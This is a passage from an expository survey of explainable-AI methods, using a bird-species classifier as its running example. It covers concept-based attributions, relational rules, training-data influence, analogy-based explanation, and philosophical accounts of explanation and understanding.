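where f_k computes the species' score from the layer's activity and ∇f_k is its gradient. If S(x) is positive, a slight move in the direction of "wingbar" raises the score. Suppose the layer has only two units and v is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one photograph is (1, 0.5), then S(x) = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. If the gradient for another is (1, −1), then S(x) = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The TCAV score is the fraction of the species' photographs for which S(x) is positive. Researchers repeat the calculation with random photographs in place of the wingbar ones, and discard the concept if the results are similar.

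The result is in terms that birders use, and nobody has to retrain the network. But a tiny positive sensitivity counts as much as a large one, and gradients can be zero for a feature that matters, as they are for the OR rule when both marks are visible. The vector may also partly represent something that accompanies the concept, such as twigs if most of the wingbar photographs show mesquite. Pazzani and colleagues point out that TCAV doesn't show where the concept appears in a photograph.

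A concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, builds the concepts into the network. One part, g, estimates how strongly each concept is present, and another part, f, sees only those estimates:

x → ĉ = g(x) → ŷ = f(ĉ)

For instance, the score for "Bell's vireo" might be 2 × broken eye ring + 1 × faint wingbar − 3 × bold spectacles. If g estimates these at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the score is 1.8 + 0.8 − 2.7 = −0.1. A birder who sees that the bird has no spectacles can change the last estimate to 0, which raises the score to 2.6, whereas a user cannot correct a heatmap this way.

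This approach requires someone to choose the concepts in advance and label them in the training photographs. The estimates can also carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. For example, a value of 0.83 instead of 0.81 for "broken eye ring" may pass information about the background to the second part of the network. Pazzani and colleagues also note that the basic model does not locate its concepts in the image.

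Pazzani and colleagues tried to both name the features in an image and show where they are. They trained a single network to predict a bird's species along with features such as its wing pattern and bill size, then made a heatmap for each feature. The "wingbar" heatmap showed which pixels mattered for that feature, although nobody had told the network where wingbars are. This doesn't prove that the network used the wingbar to choose the species, since it could have learned the two tasks partly separately. Bjøru and colleagues came closer to such proof in their 2026 experiments with gray hair and glasses, where they changed a named concept and checked whether the label changed.

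### Relations between concepts

A list of parts may not be enough to tell two categories apart. Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, give the example of a teapot and a vase that both have a handle and a spout. Their program traces a network's output back through individual filters to find the image regions that contributed most. People can then name those regions, and a second program searches for logical rules that reproduce the network's labels. One resulting explanation is that the picture shows a teapot rather than a vase because the spout is to the right of the handle.

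This adds information that neither a heatmap nor a list of concepts contains. It also shows how a rule can fit the pictures without capturing what people know about the subject. The rule holds for teapots that face right, but people know that turning a teapot around doesn't make it a vase. They also know that the spout is for pouring, which is not part of the rule.

The rules for teapots and vases matched the network's labels on 99.7% of the training images. Finzel and colleagues then disabled the filters for the concepts in the rules, along with others they considered irrelevant. The network's performance on test images fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on one of their other datasets, but stayed at 1, a perfect score, on the teapots and vases. The network may have had other ways to recognise a teapot, much as the OR rule still works if one of its two marks is missing.

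Four bird experts also ranked explanations of how a network distinguished similar species. They generally preferred pictures combined with verbal rules to either alone, and they also ranked official species descriptions highly. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.70 for sparrows but only 0.18 for blackbirds, so the blackbird rankings are weak evidence of which explanations work best.

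### Facts about the features

Most people can judge whether a heatmap is on the bird or the background, but few can tell whether a model should rely on a particular gene. Weinberger, Janizek and Lee (2019), in *Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge*, therefore supplied facts about each gene, such as how often it mutates in leukaemia and whether it regulates other genes. Their main network predicted how patients' leukaemia cells would respond to the drug dasatinib. A second network used the facts to predict how important each gene should be. The researchers trained the two together to minimise

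(1/n) Σ L(f(x), y) + λ Σ ‖Φ(f, x) − G(M)‖₁

Here L is the usual loss, Φ gives the main network's attributions, M is the table of facts and G(M) is the second network's list of expected importances. The last term penalises the main network when its attributions differ from the expected importances.

On data from 217 patients, the method had an average squared error of 0.786, compared with 0.838 for the best ordinary network. The margins of error overlap, so this is modest evidence of an improvement. Adding the facts as ordinary inputs raised the error to 1.158.

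The second network also makes it possible to explain an attribution. Weinberger and colleagues applied feature attribution to it and found that most of the important genes owed their predicted importance to "hubness", which is roughly how closely a gene's activity is linked to that of many others. For a few genes, mutations also mattered. Cancer researchers already suspected that both played a role. This partly answers "Why was it important?", but the answer is itself a list of scores and doesn't explain how a hub gene changes a cell's response to dasatinib. Their method also changes the model during training, so it cannot explain an existing model.

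### Rules about what can happen

Logical explanations can use background knowledge more directly, as rules about which combinations of features can occur. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) count a set S of features as sufficient if every input that agrees with x on S and obeys the rules has the same label as x.

In one example, a simple model predicts from census data whether someone earns at least $50,000. It answers "no" for a separated man whose household role is "not in family". Without background knowledge, the set of features sufficient for this answer contains his marital status, his household role and his sex. If the data support the rule that every man with that role is separated, his marital status follows from the other two features, and the explanation can leave it out.

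The same rule makes some counterfactual explanations unacceptable. Changing only the man's marital status to "married" would flip the model's answer, but it would create a married man with a role that the rule reserves for separated men. Yu and colleagues prove that background rules can shorten sufficient sets but never require longer ones. The rules can make change sets longer but never shorter, because each change set that is possible under the rules contains one that would have worked without them.

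They extracted rules from the data automatically and kept those with no exceptions in the training examples. On average, the rules were more than 99% accurate on new data. For a small neural network trained on the full census data, the smallest sufficient sets shrank from 7.51 features to 3.00 on average, while the smallest change sets grew from 1.40 to 2.15. The program can also list the rules behind each explanation, so users can reject an explanation if they disagree with a rule.

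However, the shorter explanations can be misleading about the model. Yu and colleagues mention a model that outputs 1 if at least two of three features are present. Suppose, similarly, that a network outputs "Bell's vireo" if it detects at least two of an eye ring, a wingbar and a long tail. The bird in the photograph has the first two but a short tail. If every short-tailed bird in the data has both an eye ring and a wingbar, then "short tail" is a sufficient set by itself, because given that rule it guarantees the label, even though the network uses a long tail as evidence for Bell's vireo. Background knowledge that consists only of correlations can therefore make an explanation shorter and worse. Avoiding this would require rules that distinguish causes from correlations, which rules extracted from a table of data don't do.

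### Distinctions without names

The main objection to this approach is that a network may rely on distinctions people have no words for. Kaufman and Kirsh explain how this can happen in radiology. Radiologists tend to look for edges, blobs and textures they can describe, whereas a network can use any statistical pattern in the pixels that helps predict the diagnosis. An explanation limited to radiologists' terms would have to leave out a pattern they have no term for, or give it the name of the nearest familiar thing. Either could make the network appear to reason like a radiologist when it doesn't.

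Methods that begin with a fixed list of concepts are the most vulnerable to this problem. Finzel and colleagues reduce it by finding the regions first and naming them afterwards. On a set of face photographs, their method revealed a rule that relied on an artefact at the picture's border, which no one would have listed as a feature of a face. People could still name the artefact once they saw it, but some patterns may be harder to recognise.

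John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim propose coining new words for such patterns in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They see the problem as one of communication between people and machines, which have different concepts. They think a good new word should be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to convey something precise. To show that this can work, they added words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words. One let users control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied.

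Both words stood for things people could already describe, so the experiments mainly show that a model can learn a new word from people. An image classifier has no vocabulary to extend, so researchers would have to attach the word to something like a concept activation vector.

There is some evidence that people can learn concepts from a machine. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concept vectors from AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, and chose positions that illustrated them. Four leading grandmasters got better at finding the program's moves in such positions after studying examples. They could do this partly because they already knew a lot about chess. Four players are also too few to show how well the method would work for other people.

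A new word also doesn't supply the background knowledge that makes familiar terms useful. Suppose birders learned to recognise a subtle feather texture that a network uses and agreed to call it "glim". They could then say that the network chose "Bell's vireo" because the bird has glim, and look for glim in other photographs. But they would have to study the birds to find out whether glim was a real trait of the species or an effect of the light in which people tend to photograph it. One of the Merlin users whom Kim and colleagues interviewed hoped that explanations might draw attention to features that birders had never considered.

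## Comparing the case with others by analogy

People can point out another case of a pattern even if they have no word for it. A birder who cannot describe the texture of a vireo's feathers can hold up a second photograph and say, "It's like this one." Some researchers think an explanation of a prediction should make this kind of comparison. Psychologists have a detailed theory of which comparisons are informative, which holds that good analogies match the relations within two cases and that shared appearance counts for little. Few of the methods that find similar cases for machine learning models meet this standard.

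### Matching relations

Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983) distinguishes attributes of single objects, such as the sun being yellow, from relations between objects, such as a planet revolving around the sun. An analogy applies relations from a familiar case, the base, to a new one, the target, and leaves out most attributes. Someone who hears that an atom is like the solar system should conclude that electrons revolve around the nucleus, not that the nucleus is yellow. Similarly, "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400" is as good an analogy as "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4", although 3 has less in common with 200 than with 2.

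Gentner and Forbus (2025) work through an analogy that explains heat by comparing it to water. In the base, a pipe joins a large beaker to a small vial, and water flows to the vial because the pressure in the beaker is higher. In the target, a metal bar joins warm coffee to an ice cube, and the listener does not yet know why heat flows along the bar.

Base: CAUSE [pressure(beaker) > pressure(vial), FLOW(water, beaker, vial, pipe)]

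Target: temperature(coffee) > temperature(ice cube), FLOW(heat, coffee, ice cube, bar)

The listener matches the two "greater than" relations and the two flows, which pairs the beaker with the coffee, the vial with the ice cube, the water with the heat and the pipe with the bar. Only the causal relation in the base is still unmatched, so the listener applies it to the heat and infers that the temperature difference causes the heat to flow.

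Things that play the same role in matching relations must correspond, and each thing can correspond to only one other. Water and coffee are both liquids, but they can't be a pair here because the coffee already corresponds to the beaker. People also prefer relations that belong to a connected system, a preference Gentner calls systematicity. The beaker is wider than the vial, and "wider" could match "hotter" as easily as "under higher pressure" does, but width has no causal link to the flow. Gentner and Forbus's program, the structure-mapping engine, scores the match that includes pressure and flow at 0.98 and the two competing matches at 0.02 and 0.0004.

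Gentner uses the same distinction to separate analogy from other comparisons:

| Comparison | Shared attributes | Shared relations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | Many | Many | Another star system is like ours |
| Analogy | Few | Many | An atom is like the solar system |
| Mere appearance | Many | Few | A sunflower looks like the sun |
| Anomaly | Few | Few | Coffee is like the solar system |

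She thinks mere-appearance matches have very limited explanatory power. For example, a photograph of a small gray warbler on a mesquite twig might look very similar to the one of the vireo without helping anyone understand why the bird in the vireo photograph is a vireo.

People often fail to find useful analogies without help. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants had to make a persuasive argument about a situation analogous to one in a film they had seen. When the two situations also looked alike on the surface, 70% of participants used the film; otherwise, 30% did. Experts are better at recalling cases that share relations but not surface features, so a program that could find such cases would be most useful to beginners.

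### Why ministers prefer Coke

The strongest argument for explaining by analogy is that people may produce most of their explanations this way. Hummel, Licato and Bringsjord (2014) begin *Analogy, explanation, and proof* with an experiment by Patalano and colleagues. Participants read that people in general are as likely to prefer Coke as Pepsi, but that ministers tend to prefer Coke, and they had to explain why. A typical answer was that ministers tend to be conservative and perhaps Coke supports conservative causes. This answer required participants to combine what they knew about ministers, companies and people's preferences.

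Hummel and colleagues model this process with a neural network called LISA. Its long-term memory includes general patterns, or schemas, such as these two:

- Preference: if a person agrees with a company, and the company makes a product, the person prefers that product.
- Agreement: if X supports a cause, and Y supports the same cause, X agrees with Y.

LISA then repeats three steps:

1. Retrieve. "Ministers prefer Coke", marked as an effect, activates similar effects in memory. This brings back the preference schema, including its causes.
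2. Map. LISA matches "ministers" with "person" and "Coke" with "product".
3. Infer. LISA copies the missing parts of the schema into the new case, so that ministers now agree with some company that makes Coke.

LISA next has to explain the agreement between the ministers and the company. It retrieves the agreement schema, maps the ministers to X and the company to Y, and infers that both support some cause. It stops when it can retrieve nothing more.

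An ordinary analogy has one base and one target, and the one-to-one rule keeps the search for correspondences manageable. The explanation about ministers breaks this rule because it draws on several sources, and "ministers" corresponds to "person" in one schema and to X in another. LISA handles this by mapping one source at a time, so the correspondences are one-to-one within each cycle but not across cycles. It can therefore map "person" and X without determining whether they are the same individual.

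Hummel and colleagues also ran LISA 60 times on the question of why ministers dislike Coke, after adding the fact that Coke once contained cocaine. It generated a causal explanation in 34 runs. The most common explanation, in 15 runs, was that ministers dislike Coke because it is immoral, and it is immoral because it once contained cocaine, which is illegal. LISA generated no explanation in 16 runs, and in the other 10 it generated claims without linking them causally to the dislike.

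The model has no way to detect when an explanation is complete or when it is nonsense. In some runs on the original question, it inferred that the drink itself supports a cause. It also had the information that ministers are conservative but never produced conservatism as the shared cause, which was the main idea in the participants' answer. The simulations show that repeated analogies can build an explanation but are weak evidence that people build theirs this way.

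If Hummel and colleagues are right, one similar photograph is rarely enough to explain a label. Explaining why the bird is a Bell's vireo might take one case to show how that species looks, another to show how a gray vireo differs, and a general schema about inherited markings.

### Neighbours and prototypes

The simplest machine method looks for a training example close to the new case. For a photograph x, a program might find the training photograph x_i that minimises

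‖h(x) − h(x_i)‖

where h(x) is the activity in one of the network's layers. The explanation is then that a similar photograph shows a Bell's vireo, so this one probably does too. Hüllermeier (2020), in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, notes that such an explanation can accompany any model's prediction. But unless the model itself predicts from neighbours, the search is only a stand-in for what the model did.

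Hüllermeier also asks, "How similar is similar?" Suppose a journal's manager learns that the journal got a B rating because a similar journal has one. The manager may wonder whether the two differ enough to justify an A. Distances also combine many attributes into one number, which doesn't show whether two photographs are close because of the birds' wings or the twigs behind them.

Prototype networks, which Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2019), build the comparison into the model. Their bird classifier learned ten prototypes for each of 200 species, and each prototype came from a small patch of a training photograph. For a new photograph, the network finds the patch closest to each prototype and calculates

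similarity = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

where d is the distance between the patch and the prototype in the network's internal representation, and ε is a small constant. The species' score is a weighted sum of these similarities. The explanation says that this part of the bird looks like that part of a training bird, and these comparisons do contribute to the prediction. Most of the Merlin users whom Kim and colleagues interviewed preferred a mock-up in this format.

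However, patches that the network treats as similar may not look similar to people. In *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021), Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues made a prototype of a bird's head match another bird's belly by altering photographs too slightly for people to notice. When they trained a network on photographs whose compression differed between species, its similarity scores depended partly on compression. A user who sees two matching patches will tend to assume they share a visible marking, but the network may have matched them on something people cannot see.

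Even when the patches look alike, the comparison is mostly about attributes. The network takes the best match for each prototype anywhere in the photograph and adds up the results. The sum doesn't represent how the parts are arranged, let alone why the arrangement matters.

### Tracing a prediction to its training examples

Influence functions ask which training examples affected a prediction, whether or not they resemble the new case. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought the method from statistics to modern machine learning in 2017. The direct approach would be to remove one example, train the model again and see how the prediction changes. Influence functions estimate that change without retraining. If z is one of n training examples, removing it changes the score f(x) by approximately

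(1/n) ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇f(x) shows how the score responds to small changes in the weights, ∇L(z) shows how the loss on z responds to them, and H describes the curvature of the average training loss.

We can check the estimate on a model with one adjustable number. Suppose the model always predicts the average of its training labels, which are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, so its prediction is 4. With a loss of half the squared error, both H and ∇f are 1, and ∇L for the example labelled 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The formula estimates that removing this example would change the prediction by −6/5, to 2.8, but the prediction would actually fall to 2.5.

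Koh and Liang applied the method to classifiers that distinguished dogs from fish. A training photograph of a dog helped a neural network correctly label one photograph of a fish. An influential example can therefore be unlike the new case, just as a close neighbour may have had little effect on the prediction.

In deep networks the estimates are often poor. Juhan Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that they can differ greatly from the results of retraining. They argued that the estimates instead approximate what would happen if someone adjusted the trained network to do worse on one example while keeping its weights and other outputs close to their original values. Weber, Shrestha and Johs (2021) list further criticisms in *Knowledge-based XAI through CBR*: the examples that such methods identify are often outliers, and different predictions can have largely the same list of examples.

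In 2025, Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom introduced MAGIC, which works backwards through the whole training run to calculate how each example affected a prediction. Its estimates came close to the results of retraining without small parts of the data, far closer than those of earlier methods. The method requires a lot of computation, and it applies to one training run with fixed starting weights and a fixed order of examples. Bruno Mlodozeniec and colleagues argued in the same year that an account of training data should cover the whole range of models that different random choices could produce. An example might matter in one run and not in another, as with the two networks that learned different field marks of the same bird from the same photographs.

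More accurate estimates of influence help explain why training produced a network that gives this label, but they do not turn the influential examples into analogies. A list of twelve photographs that raised the score for "Bell's vireo" does not show what those photographs have in common with the new one.

### Adding knowledge to old cases

Case-based reasoning is an older approach in which a program solves a new problem by retrieving a similar one and reusing its solution. Weber and colleagues use it to choose explanations. The problem is a model's input and output, and the solution is an explanation people wrote beforehand using knowledge of the subject.

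In one test, a neural network accepted or rejected 54 invented loan applications. The researchers wrote 15 explanations, such as one for applicants who had no job but were accepted because of an excellent credit score. A program compared each decision with the others and picked an explanation. It chose the right one 54% of the time when it used only the application and the decision, and 66% after the researchers added five features. One of these features marked applications that were accepted even though debt payments exceeded 75% of the applicant's income.

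That feature describes a relation between an applicant's debt and the decision, so the program was no longer comparing only the applicants' attributes. But people had to think of the relation first. The explanation also gives a reason that people consider suitable, but the network may have reached the decision in another way.

### a is to b as c is to d

Hüllermeier's own proposal compares differences between cases. Suppose the manager of journal d wants to know why it is rated B. The manager might be shown journals a and c, both rated A, and journal b, rated B, where b differs from a in the same way that d differs from c. If a and b are alike except that a publishes 100 more articles a year, the manager learns that a difference of 100 articles a year can change the rating.

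For each feature, scaled to run from 0 to 1, one measure of the match is

v = 1 − |(a − b) − (c − d)|

if both differences have the same sign, and 0 otherwise. For example, if a = 0.8, b = 0.5, c = 0.6 and d = 0.2, the differences are 0.3 and 0.4 and the match is 0.9. The program averages v over all the features. In data on 172 mathematics journals, Hüllermeier looked for an explanation of why one journal was in category C instead of B. The program found an A journal and two B journals that formed an analogy with it to a degree of about 0.98.

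This method compares relations, and c can be quite unlike a as long as the differences match. But it uses only one kind of relation, the difference between two values of the same feature. It includes no causal link between the number of articles and the rating, so by Gentner's standard the analogy has little systematicity. Averaging can also hide a mismatch, since an analogy still scores 0.8 if four of the five features match perfectly and the fifth has differences of opposite sign.

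| Method | What it compares or measures | Does it match relations? |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Overall distance between two cases | No |
| Prototype networks | Patches of two photographs | No, apart from any within a patch |
| Influence functions | Effect of a training example on a score | No, they do not compare cases |
| Case-based reasoning | Features, sometimes with added knowledge | Only those that people supply |
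| "a is to b as c is to d" | Differences between two pairs of cases | Yes, but simple ones |

### Analogies for a model that compares sentences

The most direct test of analogies as explanations concerns a model that judges how similar two sentences are. Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2022), in *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners*, explained its output for one pair of sentences by showing other pairs. Their program looks for pairs z_1 to z_k that minimise

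Σ_i (δ(z_i) − δ(x))² + λ₁ Σ_i D(z_i, x) − λ₂ Σ_i Σ_j δ_min(z_i, z_j)²

Here x is the original pair and δ is the distance the model assigns to a pair. The first term favours pairs whose assigned distance is close to that of the original. The second favours pairs whose two sentences differ from each other in the same way as the original two. A language model turns each sentence into a vector, and D measures how much the direction of the difference between a pair's vectors departs from that of the original pair. The last term rewards variety among the chosen pairs.

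One original pair of sentences described foreign logging and fishing companies, and only one of the sentences mentioned an additional "dolphin scheme". The program matched this pair with two sentences about Singapore's trade with the United States, only one of which added that Singapore is a small city-state. The topics are unrelated, but in both pairs one sentence gives extra context. Other matches were poor. For a pair about a man playing a harp and a man playing a keyboard, the program's second-ranked match was "Women are running" and "Two women are running".

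In the user study, 41 people, most with backgrounds in data science, engineering or business analytics, answered 30 questions about ten pairs of sentences. They had to predict whether the model would call each pair similar, somewhat similar or dissimilar, a forward simulation test. Each question came with an explanation from one of five methods:

- the full analogy method
- analogies chosen only by the direction of the difference
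- examples chosen separately for each sentence and then paired up
- important words, taking account of interactions between words
- important words without interactions

Participants were right more than 80% of the time with the full analogy method. They did about as well using important words with interactions, and significantly worse using the other three methods.

The result supports analogies over ordinary examples, but it doesn't show that matching relations caused the improvement. Analogies chosen only by direction also matched relations, and they did worse. The full method added variety and, more importantly, favoured pairs for which the model's output was close to the correct answer, and participants saw the model's labels for these pairs. For two sentences about people playing soccer on a beach, all three analogies were labelled "similar", which was the correct answer.

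Ramamurthy and colleagues considered whether participants could simply copy the majority label, and calculated that always doing so would have been right only 40% of the time. But that figure seems to combine all three example-based methods, and copying may have worked much better for the full method. One participant also complained that the important-words explanations gave the answer away.

### Unicorns and skin cancer

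Analogies have been less successful with lay users deciding whether to follow an AI system's advice. In *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability*, He, Balayn and colleagues (2024) tried to make medical explanations easier to follow by adding analogies. One example says that a certain pattern of glands in a biopsy is a definite sign of prostate cancer, like recognising a unicorn by its horn. They collected 600 analogies from 100 online workers and had experts assess them. Analogies that scored higher on the researchers' quality measures also seemed more helpful.

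The researchers next asked 280 people without medical training to detect skin cancer with advice from an imperfect AI system. Each of five groups saw a different kind of explanation. The analogies did not significantly improve appropriate reliance, or following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Analogies that participants could request seemed to make reliance worse in some respects. Showing only the medical half of the explanation, without the analogy, produced the best results. It made people less likely to reject good advice but more likely to accept bad advice.

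He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, had already tried analogies on a simpler task, explaining how accurate a loan-prediction system was. Those analogies did not make users' reliance on the system more appropriate either.

Structure mapping suggests why the unicorn analogy helps so little. The only relation it shares with the biopsy is that one thing is a reliable sign of another, which is already clear from the medical sentence. Nothing about horns explains why the glands look that way in cancer. The comparison with water works better because it gives the listener a cause to apply to heat. These studies are therefore stronger evidence against analogies that convey only how reliable a sign is than against analogies that convey a mechanism.

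### Guessing what the cases have in common

One objection to analogies is that listeners have to work out which similarities matter. Some of Ramamurthy and colleagues' participants had this difficulty, and one wrote that it was hard to see "in what way they were analogous". In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), a study of income predictions, participants had to guess a person's income. They were told that similarities and differences between that person and the people in the examples might help them understand the prediction, but they had to decide which ones.

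People may also guess how a model reached its prediction without noticing that they are guessing. *EUCA* (2021) reports that users grasped similar examples intuitively and trusted them, and one said they were "like a proof for my final decision". The examples gave little information about how the system reached its decisions, so users made up a process by comparing the cases. A birder who sees two vireos side by side will probably assume that the network used the eye ring, even if it relied on the twigs.

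Showing users several cases that differ in everything except the relation that matters can reduce the guesswork. Ramamurthy and colleagues give the example of a model that rates two patients as similar because of their illnesses. If the other pairs it rates as equally similar also share illnesses but vary in income and education, users can rule out social background as the reason. This still depends on the program finding suitable pairs and on users noticing the pattern.

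A more direct fix is to state the shared relation. Gentner reports that comparing two cases makes their common structure easier to see, and that people are more likely to retain it if it has a label. In the skin cancer study, however, people did best with the stated relation alone, so the second case may add nothing if the listener already understands the relation. The second case is more useful when the relation is unfamiliar or hard to describe, as when a beginner needs to see what a broken eye ring looks like.

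Stating the relation also makes the explanation easier to test. Suppose the explanation is "The network gave this label because the eye ring has a gap, as it does in that photograph." If closing the gap leaves the network's score unchanged, the explanation is probably wrong. Almost no test of this kind could refute "This bird looks like that one."

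## Giving a particular person understanding

A beginner may need a second photograph to learn what a broken eye ring looks like, whereas an expert would learn nothing from it. This difference is compatible with any theory of explanation. On pragmatic theories, which go further, information explains something only as an answer to a question that somebody asks in a particular situation.

Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) contains the best-known theory of this kind. Earlier philosophers treated explanation as a relation between a theory and a fact. Van Fraassen adds a third element, the context in which someone asks for the explanation.

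### What a why-question contains

On this account, a why-question has three parts:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

P is the topic, the statement the person wants explained. X is the contrast class, a set containing P and its alternatives, which Lipton calls foils. R is the relevance relation, which specifies the kind of reason the person wants. For example, someone who asks why blood circulates may want a cause (the heart pumps it) or a function (it carries oxygen to the tissues). An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It is true if P and A are true and the other members of X are false. It counts as an answer only if A is the kind of reason R specifies.

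Three people could look at the label "Bell's vireo" and ask "Why?" with different questions in mind:

| | Developer | Birder | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | The network output "Bell's vireo" | The bird is a Bell's vireo | The bird is a Bell's vireo |
| Alternative | It output "gray vireo" | It is a gray vireo | It is a warbler |
| Relevant reasons | Causes in the network or its training | Field marks | Differences a beginner can see |
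| Possible answer | The twigs raised the score | The eye ring is broken | The bill is thicker than a warbler's |

Van Fraassen judges an answer by how probable A is, how far A favours P over the alternatives, and how it compares with other available answers. Suppose the bird's size and location make the probability 0.4 that it is a Bell's vireo, 0.4 that it is a gray vireo and 0.2 that it is a certain warbler. The eye ring looks broken in 90% of both Bell's vireos and the warblers, but in only 10% of gray vireos. Learning that this bird's ring looks broken changes the probabilities to about 0.62, 0.07 and 0.31. This is a good answer for the birder, because a Bell's vireo is now nine times as likely as a gray vireo. It doesn't help the novice, because a Bell's vireo is still twice as likely as the warbler, the same as before.

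The calculation has to leave out the fact that the bird is a Bell's vireo, because otherwise the probability would already be 1 and no answer could raise it. Van Fraassen admits he has little to say about which other knowledge to leave out, and he is less confident about how to evaluate answers than about his analysis of questions.

A why-question arises only if the people discussing it already accept the claim it asks about and reject the alternatives. For example, if they know a bird is a gray vireo, it makes no sense to ask why it is a Bell's vireo.

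As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, defenders of traditional theories can accept that people's interests determine which fact they want explained. The controversial claim is that interests also determine whether A explains that fact, because they help determine R.

### Understanding as an ability

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also puts the audience first but thinks van Fraassen's theory lacks objectivity. He considers explanations in the traditional philosophical sense unattainable for deep networks and proposes that researchers aim for understanding instead. Scientists expect a novice in their field to work up to its best explanations, but nobody expects a doctor or parole officer who uses a model to become a computer scientist.

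People can also understand something without a verbal explanation. A subway map misrepresents the distances between stations, but passengers can use it because the lines, stations and connections are right. Someone who has played with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, may understand why planets sometimes seem to move backwards without being able to put it into words.

Knowing the answer to a why-question, however, may not be enough for understanding. Páez imagines someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the Earth but has never thought about how. This person knows why the Earth is warming but could not work out what another eruption the size of Krakatoa's would do to temperatures. Similarly, a user who knows only that twigs raised the score for "Bell's vireo" may be unable to predict how the network would classify a vireo on a fence.

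Páez takes the ability to answer such what-if questions as a sign of understanding, an idea he credits to the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003), they argue that a theory's intelligibility depends on context and can change over time. In *Scientific understanding* (2015), de Regt describes understanding as the ability to use a theory to predict how something will behave, and makes intelligibility, not truth, the crucial condition. According to *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, de Regt counts a theory as intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. By this standard, a developer understands something about the bird network if she can tell, without running it, that it will probably mislabel a gray vireo in a mesquite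 bush.

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski (2015), in *External representations and scientific understanding*, hold a related view but tie understanding more closely to truth. They argue that people can gain new knowledge of the world by manipulating a model, and that a model with literally untrue assumptions can still provide true explanations. Ylikoski's *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* proposes as a rough measure that, other things being equal, people understand something better if they can predict it more precisely and in a wider range of circumstances.

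Páez, though, does not consider every way of making such predictions good enough. He contrasts understanding how a model works with a purely functional understanding, which is knowing only which inputs go with which outputs. He compares this functional understanding to trusting an oracle. Patterns in past data may not hold in new data, and someone who knows only the patterns cannot tell when they will fail.

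Páez therefore recommends stand-in models, such as a short decision tree that approximates the network. A good stand-in fits the network closely, comes with clear information about where it stops being reliable, and is simple enough for its intended user. But researchers usually build stand-ins from the network's inputs and outputs, so a stand-in may provide little more than the functional understanding Páez rejects. To provide more, it would have to predict correctly in cases unlike those used to build it.

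### Stand-ins that are wrong in places

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 against relying on stand-ins for important decisions. She reasoned that an explanation of a black box, a model too complicated for people to follow, must be wrong somewhere, so people should use interpretable models instead. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that stand-ins are imperfect. A simple model that agreed with the network on every photograph would be just as accurate, so nobody would need the network.

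Rudin also denies that interpretable models are always less accurate. Decision trees and linear models do about as well as deep networks on many tasks, and the case for using them on those tasks is strong. Many developers think that image recognition is an exception. Explanations of interpretable models also need to be simplified. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) note in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that a complete explanation of such a model would usually be too much for a person to understand.

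Fleisher's main reply is that science is full of models that are false in places. The ideal gas law,

PV = nRT

relates a gas's pressure P, volume V, amount n and temperature T, with R here a constant. It treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract each other. The van der Waals equation corrects for both. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin, the simple law gives a pressure about 0.4% higher than the van der Waals equation if the gas fills 25 litres, and about 25% higher if it fills half a litre. Students who learn the simple law still come to understand something about gases.

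Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations, and Fleisher describes three benefits of using them:

- They make a model simple enough to understand.
- They show which factors make no important difference, as when the gas law sets the attraction between molecules to zero.
- They remove real influences so that people can see the one they are interested in.

To illustrate the last benefit, Fleisher cites a model of vampire bats that share blood with hungry neighbours. The model falsely assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, but these assumptions make it easier to see how sharing can benefit a bat in the long run. Fleisher thinks that LIME has all three benefits. It replaces the network with a simple formula, greys out patches that hardly matter, and considers only small changes to the input. The last restriction may help a loan applicant, since a slightly higher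 income is easier to achieve than a completely different credit history.

These benefits do not show that a particular stand-in is acceptable. Fleisher treats them only as evidence that a successful model's falsehoods are idealisations rather than mistakes. Knowing how often the stand-in agrees with the network is not enough to show that it is acceptable either. Suppose one bird network outputs "Bell's vireo" only when both the eye ring and the wingbar are visible, and the wingbar is visible in 98 of 100 photographs. A stand-in that mentions only the eye ring will agree with this network on at least those 98. Suppose a second network looks only for twigs, and the twigs and the eye ring are either both visible or both hidden in 98 of the 100 photographs. The same stand-in will agree with this network on those 98 too.

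The stand-in is a reasonable idealisation of the first network, because hiding the ring does change the label as long as the wingbar is visible, and a user can easily be warned about the other cases. For the second network it is a mistake, because hiding the ring changes nothing. An acceptable stand-in therefore has to be correct about the what-if questions its user will ask, within limits the user knows. A birder who photographs whole birds could rely on the stand-in for the first network, but a developer investigating errors on partly hidden birds could not.

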